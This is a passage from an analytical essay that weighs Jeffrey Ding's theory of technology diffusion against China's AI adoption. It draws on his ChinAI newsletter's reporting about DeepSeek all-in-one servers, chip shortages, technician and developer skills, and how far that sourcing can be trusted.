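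According to the same newsletter, AI reached more than 70 percent of business processes at China's "lighthouse" factories, which the government designates as models for the rest of industry. For a theory about diffusion, the gap between these factories and ordinary ones matters more than that figure.

### The case that China now adopts faster

The Chinese government has made adoption an explicit goal. Its AI Plus initiative, announced in 2024, aims to put AI to use throughout the economy, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a detailed plan in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026), the targets are 70 percent adoption in key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan applies these percentages to smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Officials could come close to such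 a target by counting new phones, or servers delivered with a DeepSeek model already installed, even if no one's work had changed.

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard make the strongest case that the policy is working. They call China's strategy "diffusion-forward" and argue that the government wants AI mainly as an input to manufacturing, where China already has scale. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says the central government sets goals, local governments turn them into their own programmes, state funds invest in the firms that build applications, and large manufacturers agree to be early customers. In December 2025 eight ministries added targets for individual production processes in industries such as steel, textiles and shipbuilding.

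Their main example is UBTECH, a robot maker based in Shenzhen. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan to bring the company into its car industry's supply chain. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*.

This shows a new industry making a product quickly, which is central to the leading-sector account, but it doesn't show that a thousand robots made car factories more productive. Chen acknowledges that humanoid robots still lack the dexterity and the models they need for factory work. He says China's deep supply chains would give it an advantage if these problems are solved in the next five to ten years. He compares robots with electric vehicles and solar panels, industries that Chinese firms came to dominate through fierce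 price competition. Ding would say that success in single industries like these reveals little about how well a country will spread a general-purpose technology.

Still, Chen and Rithmire identify an advantage that Ding's theory underrates. A government that can find a technology's first customers and pay part of the cost may overcome the reluctance to reorganise that held back Soviet factories. But local officials have reasons to meet targets only on paper. AI deployment also remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, as Chen and Rithmire concede, and Ding worries about this kind of gap between leading places and the rest.

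Concern about jobs may also slow the campaign. Lawfare describes a 2025 ruling in which a Chinese court held that a company's replacing an employee with an automated system wasn't valid grounds for dismissing him, and that firms must first try retraining, reassignment or a new contract. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that rapid adoption could bring both huge growth and social unrest. Drezner found such vested interests and political trade-offs missing from Ding's book.

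Ding has been asked several times whether China is catching up. Kaiser Kuo raised the question in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), an episode of the Sinica podcast, pointing to China's strong technology companies and its enthusiasm for open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), a podcast released the same day, five months before the State Council's plan, Ding said that China still put innovation first.

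By early 2026 Ding was more worried about the United States. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he said the test was which country could carry breakthroughs from its leading labs to small businesses in places like Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, or Iowa, where he grew up. He credited the Trump administration with recognising slow adoption as a bottleneck, but thought it had done far more harm than good to America's ability to spread AI over the coming decades. On this view, the American advantage could shrink even if the Chinese deficit persisted.

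### Whether AI will follow the old timetable

All of this assumes that AI will spread roughly as electricity and computers did, slowly and limited by the supply of engineers. There are two serious reasons to doubt that assumption.

AI can do some of the engineering needed to adopt it. Engineers had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records. If agents can do most of this work, a country with too few AI engineers could pay for agents instead, and China would gain more from that than the United States because its shortage is worse.

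Ding gives a partial answer in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), issue 360 of ChinAI, where he discusses an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor-quality AI output, and their main job became designing the agents' working environment and checking the agents' work. Ding takes this as a sign of how long similar changes will take across an entire economy. But the example also suggests that a handful of people can now do work that used to need a larger team. Engineers may become less scarce while willingness to reorganise becomes the main constraint, as it seems to have been in the Soviet Union.

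The other reason is that if the best models speed up research on their successors, the company or country at the frontier could pull further ahead, and an early lead would matter much more than it did with the dynamo. There is now some evidence that models are speeding up this research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that models at Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research.

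Ding wrote issue 360 six months earlier, in response to an Anthropic policy paper that set out two scenarios for 2028. In one, according to a hostile account in a Chinese government newspaper, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), the United States stays 12 to 24 months ahead of China. In the other, China keeps pace and authoritarian governments shape AI. Anthropic concluded that Washington should do more to keep advanced chips from Chinese labs.

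Ding compares the paper to religious dogma and disputes seven of its assumptions. The most important for his theory is that militaries could put new AI capabilities into use within weeks. He replies that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies took much longer to spread, and that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also rejects the idea that China would adopt AI faster if its models were equally good, again citing its low use of cloud computing.

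His historical evidence is a good reason to doubt that whole armies or economies will change in weeks. He is less persuasive on how fast the technology itself will improve. He jokes that people in AI governance have been saying since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away, but a run of early predictions doesn't show that the latest one is wrong. One reader commented that the post barely considers that AI might improve itself, and METR's estimate has strengthened that objection.

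Even so, faster research at one company doesn't necessarily mean faster growth in a country. A frontier lead would decide the economic contest only if rivals couldn't copy the advances and the better models were so much easier to use that firms could skip most of the slow reorganisation. METR's finding doesn't establish either condition. It does weaken the case for predicting AI's timetable from the history of electricity, because no earlier general-purpose technology contributed so much to its own improvement.

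The timetable also affects whether chip controls make sense. If AI transforms national power within two or three years, delaying Chinese labs could matter a great deal. If it takes a decade or more, as Ding expects, China has time to build its own supply chain, and the controls may speed that up. Chen says Chinese suppliers had less than 10 percent of China's AI chip market before the 2022 controls and nearly 50 percent three years later.

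## What ChinAI shows about AI adoption and engineering skills in China

ChinAI sometimes shows what happened after an organisation's AI equipment arrived. National surveys can't show this, though they can count the organisations that say they use AI. ChinAI's best example is about a server. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed close to the best American ones. Within weeks, hospitals, local governments and parts of the military were reported to be using it, and a Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March.

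In *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* (ChinAI issue 321, July 2025), Ding asked how they had done it. He found an answer in an article by Erica Zhao for Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site. These organisations typically bought an all-in-one machine, a server sold with an AI model installed, to run on their own premises. By the time Zhao wrote the article, hardly anyone was asking for these machines.

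### What happened to the machines

According to Zhao, vendors would often agree a deal, advertise the machine as ready, and only then adapt it to the customer's needs. A count of announcements from March 2025 therefore includes some machines that were not yet ready.

Many of the early buyers were state-owned enterprises and local governments that wanted to say they had adopted DeepSeek. They paid little attention to the software, or to whether a large or small version of the model was better value. Vendors told Zhao that hospital leaders often sat through demonstrations without asking questions. The companies that sold the most machines, such as H3C and the Inspur subsidiary IEIT, were established suppliers with contacts at state firms and banks, and Zhao concluded that these relationships had decided who won the business. A buyer with no questions probably isn't choosing a supplier for its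 knowledge of the buyer's existing systems, though an established supplier may know them better and that would be a good reason to choose it.

After the sale, the vendor had to test the machine's reliability, fix faults on site and teach the staff to use it, which could take months. The vendor also had to connect the model to the customer's data. A large hospital might have more simultaneous users than the machine could serve, and a small one might have computer systems so outdated that there was little to connect the machine to. Huang Zhong, a company leader who had worked with all-in-one machines for two years, told Zhao that many fields need a large model combined with several smaller ones for particular tasks, so DeepSeek alone was "obviously not enough".

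Maintenance was the last obstacle. Ding returned to the subject in early 2026 with a Leiphone retrospective by Yilun Liu, in issue 348, *China's Compute Year in Review*. Some machines ran only reduced versions of DeepSeek, and it was hard to update the software without also upgrading the hardware, a serious flaw when better models come out every few months. Many companies that inquired about a machine gave up when they realised they didn't have the skills to maintain one.

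Ding attributes the decision to sell a box partly to software piracy in the 2000s, which left many Chinese customers unused to paying for software. Vendors can avoid this problem by including the software in the price of a machine, but a vendor paid on delivery of the hardware has less reason to keep improving the software. Ding opens issue 321 with a Chinese saying about buying the wooden box and returning the pearls.

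This reluctance to pay may be weaker among consumers. In *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, a roundup from summer 2026, Ding summarises an article about Doubao, ByteDance's popular chatbot, which had introduced paid plans costing from 68 to 5,088 yuan. Doubao lost 6 million monthly users, a small share of an audience well over 100 million. Some of those who stayed wanted the price to go up, though users who stayed weren't necessarily paying.

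### How badly the machines sold

Zhao asked many people in the industry about repeat sales and heard of only one case, a research institute that had bought two more machines. The lack of repeat sales doesn't show much, because few organisations would buy a second expensive server within five months even if they were delighted with the first. The fall in inquiries is better evidence. In March vendors were complaining that too few inquiries led to orders, and from April inquiries fell from hundreds a day to a little over ten. These numbers probably describe one seller's experience, but Liu also reported later that many manufacturers still listed the machines in their catalogues and sold very few.

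However, the use of models outside all-in-one machines was growing quickly. China's National Data Administration said that by the end of June 2025 the country's AI models were processing more than 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, about 300 times as many as at the start of 2024. Much of this was people chatting with apps, which Ding wouldn't count as adoption. But China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution* cites an IDC estimate that the share of industrial firms using large models or agents in several areas of their operations rose from 1.7 to 35 percent in a year. *China's AI takes off* (2026), from Singapore's East Asian Institute, also describes a rapid move from pilot projects to deployment across the economy.

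IDC's estimate is hard to reconcile with "shallow, narrow, and slow". Some of the 35 percent may be firms with several unfinished trials, and reporting AI use in a survey is easier than getting useful results from it. Even so, Ding's title describes the machines better than it describes Chinese adoption as a whole.

### What the machines say about the theory

The case illustrates the difference between installing a technology and reorganising work around it, much as factories first installed electric motors without changing their layout. It also shows why the complementary work differs between industries, since a vendor that has solved a hospital's data problems still has to start again at a bank. *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, by Sinolytics, a consultancy that works on China, similarly finds that factories are now held back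 mainly by engineering and the state of firms' data, and no longer by access to good models.

A lack of skills explains only part of the failure. The companies that gave up because they couldn't maintain a machine are what Ding's theory would predict. The officials who bought one for publicity are a different problem, because more engineers would have helped them only if they had wanted the machine to work. They are closer to the Soviet managers whose bonuses depended on meeting targets.

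The timing is also a problem for Ding's argument. He contrasts the machines with a "fast-acting, seemingly almost biological process", a Cold War CIA phrase he uses for the kind of diffusion that suits a general-purpose technology. But he also says that electricity took four decades to raise American productivity. By that standard, a disappointing first six months is normal anywhere. S&P Global Market Intelligence found in 2025 that 42 percent of the companies it surveyed in North America and Europe had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17 percent the year before. The machines are evidence of a specifically Chinese deficit only if they failed more often than comparable American projects, or for different reasons. Buying hardware to avoid paying for software does look specific to China, but messy data and purchases made for show are common everywhere.

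### Reduced models and scarce chips

Many of the machines ran reduced models because the full one was too big for them. In *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"*, an article Ding translated, Bao (2025) explains why this was a particular problem for Chinese chips.

The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stored at one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. A server with eight cards of 96 gigabytes each has 768 gigabytes, only just enough. Many Chinese chips ran the model at two bytes per parameter, which doubled the storage needed, so the model had to be spread over several servers. The servers then had to exchange data constantly, and Chinese manufacturers had no good equivalent of Nvidia's technology for linking chips. Leading Chinese firms were getting about 10 tokens a second from four servers with 32 cards in total, while comfortable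 reading requires about 20.

The alternative was a distilled model, a much smaller one trained on the large model's answers. DeepSeek's distilled models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and a chip company could get one running in a few hours. Nearly 20 chip companies quickly announced support for them, and some said they supported "DeepSeek" without specifying which version.

Distilled models can be worth buying. One chip engineer told Bao that he once thought they had little value but now considered them important for spreading AI, because they were good enough for ordinary users. This is close to Ding's own view that widespread use of a decent technology matters more than a few people having the best one. But many buyers hadn't checked whether a distilled model was good enough for their purposes.

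The chip shortage is a bigger problem for the theory, because it affects how widely people can use a model as well as who can invent the next one. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it warned that it would have trouble serving enough users until Huawei's new Ascend 950PR systems shipped in large numbers later in the year (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates Chinese reporting that partly attributes the model's delay to moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. A country with plenty of engineers and willing customers could still adopt AI slowly if it couldn't get enough hardware.

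Ding could fit this into his theory by treating chips as a complementary technology, like the steam turbines and power stations that made electricity cheap. That seems right to me, but it weakens his advice to worry less about advanced technology reaching China. If chips limit adoption, export controls can slow the process he thinks matters most, at least until Chinese suppliers catch up.

Chinese chipmakers are making progress. Chow and Chen report that Huawei announced support for V4 on its newest Ascend chips hours after the model's release. In the same summer roundup that covered Doubao, Ding noted that Meituan, best known for food delivery, had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on 50,000 Chinese chips. He added that similar reports about the latest models from DeepSeek and its rival Zhipu were false.

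Most AI engineers learn to program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software. Ding devoted issue 361, in June 2026, to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes Huawei's efforts to make its chips work with PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building AI models, so that engineers can switch without relearning everything. In Ding's terms, CUDA is part of the shared vocabulary that lets an engineer in one industry use work done in another. China may have to rebuild some of that vocabulary for its own chips, which would occupy engineers who could otherwise help hospitals and factories.

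### Programmers, technicians and universities

ChinAI's evidence on skills mostly concerns ordinary workers, so it complements Ding's count of universities with top AI researchers. The gloomiest example is Wei Pang's *China has a Shortage of as many as 20 Million Senior Technicians* (2019), which reports that senior technicians made up about 5 percent of China's industrial workforce, compared with 40 percent in Japan and 50 percent in Germany. At one steel company, a production line stopped for two hours because a mid-level engineer was on holiday and none of the junior engineers could do the maintenance.

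Wei Pang uses welding robots to show why this matters for automation. The robot accounts for only a third of the total cost. Someone also has to design the clamps that hold the parts, program the robot, and adjust it when the welds go wrong, and experienced welders are the best people to do much of this work. For small batches, programming can take longer than welding by hand. Wei Pang blames the shortage for the low use of welding robots in China, where only 20 to 30 percent of their potential use had been realised, compared with 70 percent or more in Germany and Japan.

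Another of the article's examples concerns AI directly. A company called Cobot Technology was building a machine to sort shiitake mushrooms, but its accuracy got stuck at 85 percent. The engineers discovered that many of the training images were mislabeled. They asked the factory manager, who was the best judge of mushrooms there, to help label the images, and accuracy jumped. Implementers and innovators were talking to each other, but the crucial person was neither an engineer nor an AI specialist, so Ding's focus on engineers may be too narrow for this kind of work.

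Small firms had little reason to train such people, and more university places in AI wouldn't change that. Small firms in China survived for about three years on average, compared with eight in the United States and twelve in Japan. A worker takes years to become expert and might then leave for a competitor.

But the shortage was less of a barrier than one might have expected in 2019. China installed about twice as many industrial robots in 2024 as it had that year. Large car and battery factories can hire the technicians they need, but small manufacturers may still be struggling. The growth at least shows that a country can automate much of its industry while short of the skilled workers Wei Pang describes.

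Surveys of programmers are more encouraging. Tu and Zheng (2024), in *The 2024 China Developer Survey Report is here!*, report that 69 percent of developers surveyed by CSDN, China's largest online community for software developers, were using AI tools and another 25 percent planned to. In a 2024 survey by Stack Overflow, an international website for programmers, 62 percent were using them. The comparison is rough because both surveys reach people who visit programming websites, but it gives no sign of a Chinese lag. The Chinese developers also seemed to find the tools useful. Some 38 percent thought AI coding assistants saved 20 to 40 percent of their work, although 36 percent said they sometimes had to redo the code.

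These respondents are much closer to the broad engineering base in Ding's theory than people who publish conference papers are. Their most common pay band was 8,000 to 17,000 yuan a month, and only about half worked in the software industry. Still, programmers are the easiest people to persuade to use AI, and their enthusiasm doesn't mean that a county hospital can afford to hire a programmer.

A later survey by the software company JetBrains shows that comparing countries by their use of a single AI coding tool can mislead. Tai and Kulikova (2026) report that 26 percent of Chinese developers used GitHub Copilot, an American coding assistant, against 38 percent worldwide. But 23 percent used Cursor, a newer American tool, against 11 percent worldwide, and many used Chinese alternatives such as Alibaba's Tongyi Lingma.

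The best statistical support for Ding's emphasis on skills comes from Europe. In *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, Ding recommends a study which found that countries and industries with more human capital had higher AI adoption ten years later. Differences in human capital accounted for up to half of the differences in adoption. The long delay fits his theory. However, the firms with the most skilled workforces drove the result, which suggests that concentrated talent may matter more than he thinks, and a broad base of skills less.

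Universities are changing quickly, though not always in ways that help. In issue 334, *How AI is "Transforming" a Chinese University's Humanities Program*, Ding translates an interview with a sociology professor under the pseudonym Qiaoqiao. Her university records every class, and AI software counts how many students look up when she explains a concept. Supervisors, mostly from science and engineering, then judge her teaching. When she said that the choice of a fieldwork site is sometimes a matter of fate, one supervisor accused her of promoting fatalism.

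This shows an institution that has adopted AI thoroughly, in the sense of changing how people work, and has quite possibly made the teaching worse. Victor Seow's question about who decides what counts as successful adoption applies here, because the administrators would presumably call the system a success, and it would count as one in an adoption survey. The case is almost no evidence about training engineers.

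According to the same interview, at least five universities had stopped admitting sociology undergraduates since that summer. An article Ding offered readers in May 2026 was headlined "Chinese Universities Discontinue Over 5,000 Majors in Five Years". Chinese universities can evidently shift resources between subjects quickly. It is much harder to find out whether the new courses produce people who can fix a hospital's data.

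### How much weight the newsletter can bear

Trade journalists talk to salespeople and engineers who know which deals fell through, so ChinAI includes details that official figures leave out. Ding's review of 2025 gives an example from the business of leasing computing power. A cloud company might do 20 percent of the work on a project but report all the revenue to push up its share price. If several partners do this, anyone adding up their accounts will count the same project several times.

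But the evidence is weaker than the number of issues suggests. Zhao's article, Liu's retrospective and Bao's piece on chips all rely on Leiphone's reporting, and Liu was partly summarising what the site had already published, so they are closer to one source than three. Bao's interviewees all appear under pseudonyms. Vendors also know less about how doctors used the machines they had than about why customers stopped calling.

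Ding's selection of articles is a further problem. In his roundup issues, he offers ten articles and lets readers vote on which he should translate, giving extra weight to paying subscribers. Readers chose the interview with Qiaoqiao this way, but Ding draws up the list. He also tends to pick articles that correct foreign misconceptions, which is how his interviewer in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* describes the newsletter. When the misconception is that China is adopting AI at astonishing speed, the corrections will tend to support his theory.

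His framing can also be more pessimistic than his source. According to the headline of Zhao's Leiphone article, in Ding's translation, machines with the full DeepSeek model were selling badly and the market was chasing scattered sales of cheaper ones. "Shallow, narrow, and slow" is Ding's own verdict. A reader who saw only the headline might conclude that customers had stopped overpaying.

To his credit, Ding links to the originals and translations, which makes this easy to check. He also marks the passages he has shortened, and often publishes material that doesn't suit his argument, such as the developer survey. In ChinAI's fourth-anniversary issue, he warned that newsletters dominated by one voice can do harm if they get too big.

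To test the DeepSeek boom more fairly, a researcher could pick twenty of the 72 governments on the think tank's list at random, visit them a year or two later, and find out whether anyone still used the system and for what. Doing the same in twenty American cities that had announced AI projects would allow a comparison between the two countries, which ChinAI can't provide.
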